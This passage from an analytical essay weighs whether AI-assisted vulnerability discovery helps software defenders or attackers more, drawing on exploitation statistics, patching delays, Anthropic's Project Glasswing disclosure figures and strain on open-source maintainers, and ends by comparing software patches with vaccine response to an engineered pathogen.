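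Garrity also grouped flaws by publication date. About 200 of those published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days, close to his comparison figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by only 10%. For every 100 flaws published, VulnCheck added 1.4 to its list, down from a peak of 2.7 in the second half of 2023. Garrity cautions that this ratio may still rise, because exploitation can come months or years after publication.

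If a patch is ready when the CVE entry appears, no patching schedule can beat the first attack on 23% of the exploited flaws in the table. For another 15%, patching within a day is fast enough, but taking a month may not be. For the remaining 61%, a monthly schedule is fast enough if the organisation keeps to it.

A patch can prevent later attacks even if it comes too late to stop the first. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents within organisations, before Microsoft had patched it. Three more did so after the patches came out in late July, according to Help Net Security. A customer who patched promptly would have been safe from those three.

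### Flaws that AI tools found

Garrity also identified 1,061 catalogued flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. He found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the 1.4% for all flaws. He concludes that attackers are no more likely to use AI-found flaws than other flaws, and that people have so far exaggerated the effect of AI on vulnerability discovery.

The two percentages are only roughly comparable. The 1.4% compares attacks on flaws of any age with the flaws published in one half-year, while the 1.3% follows one particular group of flaws, many of them recent. With only 14 cases, the true rate could also be anywhere between roughly 0.7% and 2.2%. More importantly, all 1,061 are flaws that somebody reported. If a criminal uses AI to find a flaw and keeps it secret, the flaw may enter the catalogue only after a victim discovers the attack, and nobody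 will credit it to AI. Garrity's count is therefore good evidence about flaws that researchers find and disclose, but it provides little evidence about those that attackers find for themselves.

### What observed exploitation leaves out

These figures all depend on somebody noticing an attack. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders had spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them, and 122 days in espionage cases. Cases involving one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, averaged 393 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Organisations typically keep the relevant logs for only 90 days, so the record of the first break-in may be gone by the time they find the intruder. The first observed attack can come much later than the first actual one, so the true delays before exploitation are probably shorter than the published ones.

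The number of flaws known to be exploited also depends on which software and sources analysts monitor. A third of the flaws VulnCheck newly listed as exploited were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and especially in add-ons for WordPress. Garrity links the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to security companies that monitor WordPress and began assigning CVE numbers to its flaws on a large scale. One of these companies, Patchstack, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws, while CISA was the first for 19. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495, and only 12 of those were on CISA's list.

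VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells data on exploited flaws. Customers have most reason to pay for that data when flaws are numerous but only a few matter, which is what Garrity found. VulnCheck also assigns CVE numbers, and it assigned those for 34 of the 495 flaws. None of this makes the counts wrong, and outsiders can check the entries because VulnCheck's list is free. Mandiant and Rapid7 also have a commercial interest, since they sell help against intrusions and alarming figures help them sell it.

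### How long defenders take

In the 2026 edition of its yearly report on data breaches, the US telecoms company Verizon put the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32. The share of flaws on CISA's list that organisations had fully remediated fell from 38% to 26%. With so few flaws fully remediated, the median presumably covers only completed repairs. The Zero Day Clock uses a much shorter figure of about 20 days to test and deploy a patch, so the figures for defenders conflict as well.

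Patching within 43 days would have been fast enough to stop WannaCry, which struck 59 days after the patch was released. But that is too slow for at least 39% of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's count, because attackers were using those within a month.

The 26% figure measures full remediation, which is a stricter standard than coverage, the share of machines patched. A company that has patched 990 of its 1,000 servers has 99% coverage but has presumably not fully remediated the flaw. Which measure matters more depends on the attack. High coverage reduces the damage from ransomware that spreads indiscriminately, but a spy targeting this particular company may need only one of its ten unpatched servers.

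The patching workload has grown quickly. Hackaday (2026) reports that by the second week of November 2026, Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes that year, nearly 1,100 of them in the November batch. Microsoft averaged about 100 a month in 2025. Attackers were known to be using only one of the flaws in the November batch. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws that received CVE numbers in 2026, only about 200 had reached CISA's list. Most patches therefore fix flaws that nobody is known to be exploiting, but administrators can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will use.

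### Why patching is slow

A patch can break a working system, as with the NHS trusts' clinical systems, so administrators test it first, ideally on a copy of the system. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that security fixes can also introduce new vulnerabilities. A company that skips the tests can patch sooner but is more likely to cause an outage.

Many updates also require a restart. Restarting edge devices, the routers and remote-access gateways that connect an organisation to the internet, may disconnect everyone who relies on them. Mandiant notes that these devices have strict uptime requirements and recommends patching them in stages so that the business can keep operating. The devices patched last stay vulnerable for longer.

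Owners often don't know all the devices and software they have. Companies install edge devices and forget about them, so the devices appear in no inventory and nobody patches them. A software product can also contain components from dozens of other makers, and a customer who reads that one component has a flaw may not realise that they use it.

Other devices can no longer receive patches because the maker has stopped supporting them or has gone out of business. The owner has to replace the device, isolate it or accept the risk. In the first half of 2026, CISA issued a separate directive on unsupported edge devices.

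Delays in installing a patch are more dangerous because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch itself. In 2004 the security researcher Thomas Dullien, better known as Halvar Flake, built BinDiff, a tool that compares a program before and after a security fix. The comparison shows what the maker repaired, and so where unpatched copies are weak. A maker has to release the patch to protect its customers, but anyone who has not installed it then faces better-informed attackers.

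### The OpenSSH flaw of November 2026

By the first week of November 2026, a flaw had become public in OpenSSH, a free program administrators use to log in to computers remotely. On certain systems, the flaw let outsiders into accounts that should not have accepted any password. Attacks followed within about a week of the first reports.

The security company GreyNoise saw a group attack its honeypots in Southeast Asia and install a backdoor, a hidden way back in, that was apparently written with AI. WatchTowr linked other attacks to cryptocurrency and to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. A third company, Previdian, recorded attempts from 13 internet addresses in nine countries. On 9 November CISA added the flaw to its list and gave federal agencies three days, until 12 November, to patch it. Verizon's median of 43 days is about 14 times as long.

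CISA lists a flaw only after an attack, so even an agency that met the deadline could have been exposed for several days. The deadline did not apply to private companies.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that in practice the flaw mainly affected Alpine Linux, a compact version of the Linux operating system. Better-known versions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat were safe. But developers often download ready-made software packages, known as container images, that include Alpine, so a company that ran only Ubuntu on its own servers could still have had the flaw in an image built by someone else. The researcher who found the flaw advised people to check these images as well. Owners who could not update immediately could switch off password logins as a workaround.

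Hackaday also quotes the OpenSSH developers as saying they had seen several cases in which AI tools identified a security bug and a different researcher then found it independently. The developers have therefore decided to release fixes more often instead of batching them. Their experience is some evidence against Rescorla's view that two people are unlikely to find the same flaw. More frequent releases deliver fixes for known flaws sooner, but they also give administrators more updates to test and install.

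### Why poorly resourced organisations may lose ground

Averages hide large differences between organisations. Murphy and Stone distinguish leading-edge organisations, such as the big technology companies, from "trailing-edge" ones, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite a UK government survey in which only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year, and 32% had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Some businesses without such a policy may still have computers that update themselves, but even a two-week policy would be far too slow for a three-day deadline.

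Murphy and Stone argue that such firms will lose ground even if AI helps the best defenders. In their view, the number of attacks has so far depended on the supply of skilled attackers, because vulnerable companies are plentiful. A criminal attacks only when the expected return is greater than the cost, so a small firm can neglect its security for years without being attacked. AI reduces the cost by doing work that used to require a skilled person. Suppose an attack on a firm brings in $3,000 on average. If it costs $5,000, nobody has a financial reason to launch it. If the cost falls to $500, the firm becomes a target, although its defences are no worse than before.

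They also expect AI to let attackers develop exploits sooner. By the time a slower firm matches the speed of today's best defenders, that speed may no longer be enough.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that heavy investment by both sides eventually favours defence hardly applies to these firms, because it assumes that the defender invests. In the earlier example of 100 flaws, suppose better tools raise the share that the software maker and the attackers each find from 50% to 90%. The number of flaws that attackers can use falls from 25 to 9 for a customer with complete patch coverage, but rises from 40 to 58 for one with 40% coverage.

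When Apple or Google improves its security, weaker organisations that use its devices or rent its servers benefit too. Murphy and Stone accept this but reply that many of these customers also run in-house software and unusual set-ups that need separate investment. A firm can reduce the problem by moving to standard services that update automatically, though it first has to pay for the move.

The evidence for the surge in attacks on small firms that Murphy and Stone predict is still incomplete. VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month has stayed level, and Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. But the number of victims could rise without changing VulnCheck's count, because attackers could break into ten thousand small firms through one old flaw.

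Ransomware gangs post on their websites about the organisations they claim to have robbed, and the number of these posts is a closer measure. Rapid7 counted 8,835 in 2025, 46% more than the 6,034 in 2024. The increase fits the prediction, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed, and gangs have reasons to exaggerate.

Faster patching would prevent only some intrusions. In 43.9% of the incidents that Rapid7 investigated in 2025, the attackers logged in with valid accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication, and in 24.6% they exploited a software flaw. Mandiant, which has different clients, attributes 32% of intrusions to exploits.

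A shortage of staff also matters after a break-in. In 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, one criminal group got in and passed its access to another. The median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the groups now tend to arrange it in advance. Even a small team had some chance of noticing the first intruder within eight hours, but no team can react within 22 seconds without automated defences.

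Murphy and Stone observe that companies tend to increase security spending dramatically after a successful attack. But companies rarely have to pay for the harm that leaked personal data does to their customers, so they may still spend less than the total damage would justify.

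## Whether finding flaws faster makes software safer

If a program contained a fixed number of flaws and its makers repaired every one they found, faster search would eventually leave attackers with nothing to use. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, each repair barely changes how many remain, and attackers can study the patch to learn how to attack users who haven't installed it. Researchers disagreed about which description fits real software long before AI made flaws easier to find.

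### Whether the stock of flaws runs out

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that finding flaws makes software safer, based on public records of flaws in four operating systems, including Windows NT and Red Hat Linux. He looked for a decline in the rate of discovery as each system aged, which would suggest that searchers were running out of flaws. He mostly chose assumptions that favoured finding a decline, but still found no clear evidence that the searching had improved the software.

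*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, found that the rate at which people reported old flaws in OpenBSD fell over time. OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. The study covered seven and a half years and fifteen versions, during which people reported 140 flaws. Ozment and Schechter used the code's history to work out when programmers had introduced each flaw, so they could separate old flaws from those that arrived with later versions. About 62% of the flaws were already in the code at the start of the period, as were 61% of the lines in the final version. The statistical evidence for the decline was strong, but the decline was slow, and the median old flaw went unreported for at least 2.6 years.

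So the number of flaws in unchanged code can fall over time, at least in a project that audits its code carefully. But new code brings new flaws, and these made up 38% of the flaws reported in OpenBSD. Both studies count reports and can't measure how hard people searched, so a fall in reports may mean that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are looking.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

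The value of repairing a flaw depends largely on rediscovery, the chance that a second searcher will find the same flaw. If attackers would never have found the flaw, repairing it prevents no attack.

Two studies from 2017 give quite different estimates of how often different people find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the US research institute RAND, examined about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. On average, a flaw remained secret for 6.9 years after its discovery. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It estimated that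 a second person finds between 15% and 20% of flaws within a year.

Much of the difference comes from which flaws each study examined. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that skilled people had chosen to keep and exploit, probably including many that were hard to find. Herr and his co-authors studied openly reported flaws in popular programs, where many other people were looking. Ablon and Bogart also counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would have missed a second group that found the same flaw and kept it secret.

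The two figures also measure different things. Ablon and Bogart's figure measures how fast public research disarms an attacker. Someone with 100 secret flaws would lose only about six in a year, which supports Rescorla. Herr, Schneier and Morris's figure measures how often other people find flaws that a software maker already knows about. They will find 15 to 20 of every 100 within a year, so leaving known flaws unrepaired is dangerous.

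A rough calculation suggests that repair is usually worthwhile even at the lower rediscovery rate. Suppose a maker repairs 100 flaws, six of which others would have found within a year, and one rediscovery in ten is by a criminal. Without the repairs, every machine is exposed to an average of 0.6 flaws that criminals can use. With the repairs, criminals can learn about all 100 flaws from the patches, but only unpatched machines are at risk. If criminals exploit 1.4 of the 100, which is VulnCheck's recent ratio of exploited to published flaws, and 80% of machines are patched, the average machine is exposed to 0.28 flaws. If only 50% are patched, the figure is 0.7, and the repairs do slightly more harm than good. If the rediscovery rate is 15% or more, repair reduces exposure however few machines are patched.

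### What AI-assisted search has found

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested automated search and repair together in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The finalists built systems that worked without human help on real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The organisers had planted 70 flaws. Between them, the systems found 54 (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Planted flaws are convenient for testing because the organisers know the right answer, but they may be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of human review.

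Members of the winning team then helped Microsoft build a scanner called MDASH. According to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*, the scanner found 16 flaws in Windows, which Microsoft patched in April and May 2026. In a separate test, it found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in an unpublished program, with no false alarms. Microsoft did not disclose how many false alarms it produced on Windows.

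Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the clearest case of a software maker that kept up with the new tools. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it repaired in all of 2025. Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and repaired 271 flaws in a single release, Firefox 150.

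Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes from this that "the defects are finite". Its engineers had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and they argue that Firefox's designers divided it into parts so that people could understand it. They also argue that attackers used to benefit when people could find flaws that machines could not, because an attacker could spend months of expert time finding one flaw while the maker had to find them all. This advantage shrinks if a machine can find everything an expert can.

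Later releases are a partial test of that claim. Hackaday reports that Firefox 160, released in November 2026, fixed almost 100 catalogued flaws. That is fewer than 271, but one catalogue entry can cover several flaws and the search tools had probably improved, so we can't tell from the count whether the stock is running low. Mozilla itself warns that flaws may multiply as fast as the tools can find them if AI writes more of the code and people stop understanding it.

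Other makers are also fixing far more flaws than before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in November and about 14 times its monthly average for 2025. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious catalogued flaws across 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. These makers employ people to repair their products, but much of the world's software depends on volunteers for repairs.

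### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 partners, mostly makers of important software, access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that the company's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. In the open-source projects, the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical.

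By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the programmers who maintain the open-source projects, and these maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic said the number was low because most maintainers were still within the 90 days its policy allows before it publishes details, some had probably issued patches without announcing them, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

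In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first totals of reports and patches on Anthropic's public dashboard for flaws of all severities. Anthropic (2026) gives the corresponding totals for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
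| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched faster, but the backlog still tripled, with between six and seven additional reports for each additional patch. The 90-day period explains less of the backlog than it did in May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws would have been patched more than five months later. The true share could be higher if Anthropic missed some patches, or if many of the early reports were duplicates since removed from its totals.

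Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. That figure presumably covers only flaws that have already been patched, so it can't be used to predict how long the rest will take.

### What the Glasswing numbers measure

Anthropic's dashboard also gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, which is easy to misread. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the reviewed candidates are only about 17% of the total. They aren't a random sample, because Anthropic prioritises those that look most serious. A further 3,225 findings went straight to maintainers without the same independent check. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that the rate also includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainers will not fix.

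Maintainers also often rate flaws as less severe than Claude does. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

The number of repairs is in dispute too. In November, Garrity put it at 217 in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's dashboard gives 629, which covers every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched. Cornelißen treats the 217 as part of that total. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic keeps the details of a flaw secret for a while after the patch comes out, so that users have time to install it.

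The choice of count greatly affects the trend. Garrity writes that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between early September and early November. Over about the same period, the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity's own list of catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic has 442 entries, which also suggests that 217 is too low. But 629 is only 12% of the flaws reported, so the higher number weakens his criticism without refuting it.

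Neither count includes most of the work by Glasswing's partners. If Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to find a flaw in its own product and fixes it without announcing it, outsiders cannot count it. Anthropic publishes only totals and a few examples for the partners, such as 2,000 bugs at the internet company Cloudflare, because details could help attackers before users have installed the patches. Bruce Schneier objected to this secrecy in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He found the data odd and said it was a big problem that Anthropic was in effect asking people to trust the company.

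Companies may well be repairing a much larger share of flaws than volunteers. In the first three weeks after Anthropic began selling a scanner for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times the number of open-source patches known at the time. This figure also comes from the company selling the product. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses repairing their own code, which means they don't have to report a flaw to a volunteer and wait.

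### Overloaded maintainers

The increase in reports goes far beyond Anthropic. GitHub, the website where most open-source developers keep their code, received a few hundred private reports a week in January 2026 and more than 3,000 a week through most of May, according to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability reports are arriving faster than GitHub can review them* (2026). GitHub also checks flaws before automatically alerting projects that use the affected code. It published a record 1,560 checked advisories in May, but some were taking weeks to appear, which delays the warning to users.

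Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has had mixed experiences with these reports. In May he spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed, and only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic had sent him 45 reports by November. Of the 34 whose results were public, curl's developers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where anyone can help with them.

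Yet Stenberg also credits Anthropic's newer scanner with helping to find one of the most serious flaws in curl for years, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, an encryption library, found only two false reports among 74. The difference may lie partly in what each project counts as a vulnerability, since a real bug may be of no use to an attacker.

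The newer OSS Scanner sends its findings to maintainers without human review. Anthropic opened it to open-source projects in October because its own reviewers had become a bottleneck. Before the launch, professional testers checked 97 serious findings. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling", but said that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Even so, the scanner shifts the work of review from Anthropic to maintainers, and the company recommends it only for teams that can already keep up with verified reports.

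In a pilot whose results they published in November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). GitHub's staff removed the duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and proposed a repair. They spent about two days on each project, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and shipped 14 of the fixes in official releases.

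The 56% fixed in the pilot may not be comparable with Glasswing's 12%. Anthropic defines its 629 patches on one page as fixes that maintainers have released and on another as fixes that have "landed", which may mean only that a maintainer has added them to the code. If the first definition is right, the comparable share in the pilot is 14%. The six projects had also received grants from a GitHub security fund, so their maintainers may have had more time than most. The pilot still makes a good case for sending a repair with each report. One maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-editing program, said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a report. At that rate, Glasswing's 5,087 reports would take about 2,500 to 5,100 hours.

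Money helps only if it pays for maintainers' time or reduces their work. In March, AI and software companies gave $12.5 million to two open-source security initiatives. According to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps lead the Linux project, welcomed the practical help but said that grants alone would not solve the problem. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for its services. The credits will support patching, automation and designs that close off whole classes of attack (TNW, 2026).

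### Signs that rediscovery is rising

The 2017 estimates date from when people searched for flaws mostly with their own skills and tools, whereas thousands now give the same code to the same few AI models. In May 2026, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" in reports to the project's security list and warned that anyone who finds a bug with AI should expect somebody else to have found it too, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

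The OpenSSH developers had already described such rediscoveries in August, and they now release fixes more often because of them. In October, Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing* (2026) quoted their conclusion that adversaries "are likely to be able to discover these bugs too". By November the developers were describing cases in which AI agents had rediscovered a bug within hours, according to Root.cz's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 řeší kritickou zranitelnost systémů s musl libc*. They now think long embargoes, in which a maker keeps a flaw secret while preparing its patch, may help attackers more than defenders.

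Glasswing offers weaker evidence that other people are finding the same flaws first than Garrity, one of its critics, believes. He took the rise in duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as confirmation. But Anthropic's glossary defines a ledger duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise reflects Anthropic finding the same bugs more than once. His September analysis includes a more relevant figure: maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. In one case, VulnCheck found that a company called AISLE had discovered and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic's report.

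These cases don't give a rate that can be compared with the 2017 estimates. If the trend is real, though, repair becomes more valuable and delay more dangerous. Rescorla's argument depends on attackers being unlikely to find the flaws that defenders repair. When both use similar tools, each repair is more likely to remove a flaw that attackers have found or soon will. Glasswing's backlog is a greater worry for the same reason. Anthropic keeps the details of the 4,458 flaws without a known patch private until its deadlines pass, but someone with a comparable model could still find them.

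### Whether AI helps attackers first

One argument for expecting AI to help attackers before defenders is that models should become good at attack sooner, because success at attack is easier to check automatically. Developers train AI models partly by letting them try a task many times and rewarding success, which works best when a program can judge the result. A program can check whether an exploit gets into a system, but no finite number of tests can establish that a system is secure, because that claim covers every possible attack.

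The argument is right about whole systems, but defenders do much of their work in smaller steps that a computer can check. A maintainer can run a working exploit to confirm a report at once, then run it again after the repair to see whether the exploit still works. Other tests show whether the program still does its job. In DARPA's contest, the automated systems repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, or 80%. The large gap between flaws found and flaws fixed in Glasswing comes mainly from a shortage of people to review reports and write repairs, so it is not good evidence that AI is bad at repair.

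A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. It may block one exploit while a slightly different one still works, or it may break something the tests don't cover. Anthropic warns users of its scanner that a proposed patch can break their code, so people still review the patches. Automated patching reduces the human work in each repair but doesn't eliminate it, and it doesn't protect machines whose owners never install the patches.

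Hardening can protect software from flaws that nobody has found, for example by reducing the amount of code that a stranger can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for needlessly exposed code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, anyone on the internet could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. The developers' changes in version 10.6 removed strangers' access to about 20% of the code they could previously reach. Hardening usually makes software somewhat less convenient or compatible. Version 10.6 also compresses data less effectively, because the developers disabled a feature that attackers could use to recover secrets.

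Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust remove a whole class of flaws. In older languages such as C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers often exploit this. Rust normally stops a program before it can do this, and its compiler rejects other memory errors before the program runs, such as using memory that has already been released. Google reported in 2024 that memory flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its programmers began writing most new code in memory-safe languages. They left most of the old code as it was, which kept the cost down. Even Mozilla, which helped create Rust, says it can't afford to stop everything and rewrite decades of C++.

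Rust also does not prevent flaws unrelated to memory safety. VulnCheck knows of real attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. One is in Ghost, a publishing program written in JavaScript, which is already memory-safe. The flaw lets an outsider insert commands into Ghost's database queries, which switching languages would not have prevented.

Formal proof is the most direct answer to the argument about checking. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code does it for every possible input. A computer can check each step of the proof, so security in this limited sense does have a yes-or-no test. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers published their proof in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C, ran to some 200,000 lines itself, and took around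 20 person-years, including the time spent developing the tools.

Proofs took so much work that they made sense only for small, critical programs. AI could reduce that work considerably, because a model can try many possible proofs and the checker will reject the bad ones. People would still have to decide what the program should do, and a proof is only as reliable as that description and its assumptions about the hardware. A proof also wouldn't stop a criminal from logging in with a stolen password.

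## Whether medicine and public health can answer an engineered pathogen

Developers can make a vaccine, like a software patch, only after somebody has identified the particular threat. But vaccines are harder to distribute, so designing one quickly would not be enough to answer an engineered pathogen the way Microsoft answered the flaw behind WannaCry. Microsoft could copy its patch for almost nothing and offer it to every customer at once. A health service has to obtain each dose, deliver it and persuade someone to accept it, and the disease spreads in the meantime.

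### Where a vaccine works like a patch

The comparison holds best for design. Many modern vaccines are built on a reusable platform, in which developers change only the part that teaches the body to recognise the new pathogen. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine uses mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions to the body's cells. The company settled the design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence.

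Researchers often find a software flaw before anyone has exploited it, whereas doctors usually discover a new pathogen because people are already ill. If an infection spreads for weeks before it causes symptoms, the outbreak may be large by the time anyone starts work on a vaccine.

Testing a vaccine also takes longer than testing a software patch. An administrator can test a patch on a copy of the system and remove it if something breaks. Vaccine developers have to test on volunteers, in stages, and cannot take back a dose. To learn whether the vaccine prevents disease, they normally have to wait until enough people in a comparison group have fallen ill.

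Software patches need almost no manufacturing and can be installed remotely, but every dose of a vaccine needs ingredients, factory time and often refrigeration. A health worker has to reach each person, often twice, and protection takes days or weeks to develop. People can also refuse vaccination, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) lists vaccine hesitancy among the significant barriers to a fast response, along with unstable funding and supply chain shortages.

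Within a week, engineers had rebuilt the computer systems of nearly all the general practices infected by the WannaCry ransomware, but medicine cannot bring back people who die from an engineered pathogen before a vaccine is available.

### COVID-19, from sequence to coverage

Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the first vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December, and gave the first doses outside trials on 8 December. That vaccine was the fastest in a study by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. CEPI (2022) found that the vaccines it studied took between 326 and 706 days to go from sequence to emergency authorisation.

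The first Covid-19 vaccine arrived in 326 days, faster than any earlier vaccine against a new disease. But *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?*, from Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, reports 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths in that time, and describes both figures as likely underestimates.

For much of the world, the time to authorisation was also less than half of the wait for a vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted every country to vaccinate 40% of its people by the end of 2021, 720 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 90 countries missed the target and over 40 did not reach even 20%. In the terms used earlier for software, detection and development took the same 326 days for everybody,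 but delivery took another six days for the first British patient and more than a year for most people in the poorest countries.

### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 CEPI proposed cutting vaccine development time to 100 days, and the G7 and G20 governments endorsed the proposal. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* defines the goal as a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Mass vaccination could therefore start on day 100, when most people would still be unvaccinated. The wider international version of the mission also covers tests and treatments.

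The plan is to do as much of the work as possible before an outbreak. Scientists would develop prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses, and governments would keep trial sites, laboratories and factories ready. CEPI acknowledges that such speed carries risks, especially to safety, which experts need to evaluate in advance.

Barnsley and colleagues estimated what the mission would have achieved against COVID-19. They fitted a model of the pandemic to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then moved the start of vaccination 232 days earlier, to 20 April 2020, and kept each country's actual pace of roll-out.

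| Scenario | Deaths prevented by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Vaccination starts on day 100, restrictions as they were | 8.33 million |
| The same, but countries lift restrictions earlier | 5.76 million |
| Day 100, plus more manufacturing and better delivery, restrictions as they were | 11.01 million |
| The same, but countries lift restrictions earlier | 9.20 million |

The 8.33 million is 57% of the excess deaths in that period, so roughly 6 million people would still have died. More than half of the people saved would have been in lower-middle-income countries, where many were still unvaccinated when the delta variant arrived in 2021. High-income countries would have avoided fewer deaths, 1.33 million, because their actual campaigns had already prevented most of the deaths that vaccines could.

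The first two rows differ because societies can choose how to use a faster vaccine. If governments reopen sooner, the vaccine saves fewer lives than it otherwise would, but countries have about 70 fewer days of restrictions on average. The last two rows suggest that factories and clinics matter a good deal even when a vaccine arrives early.

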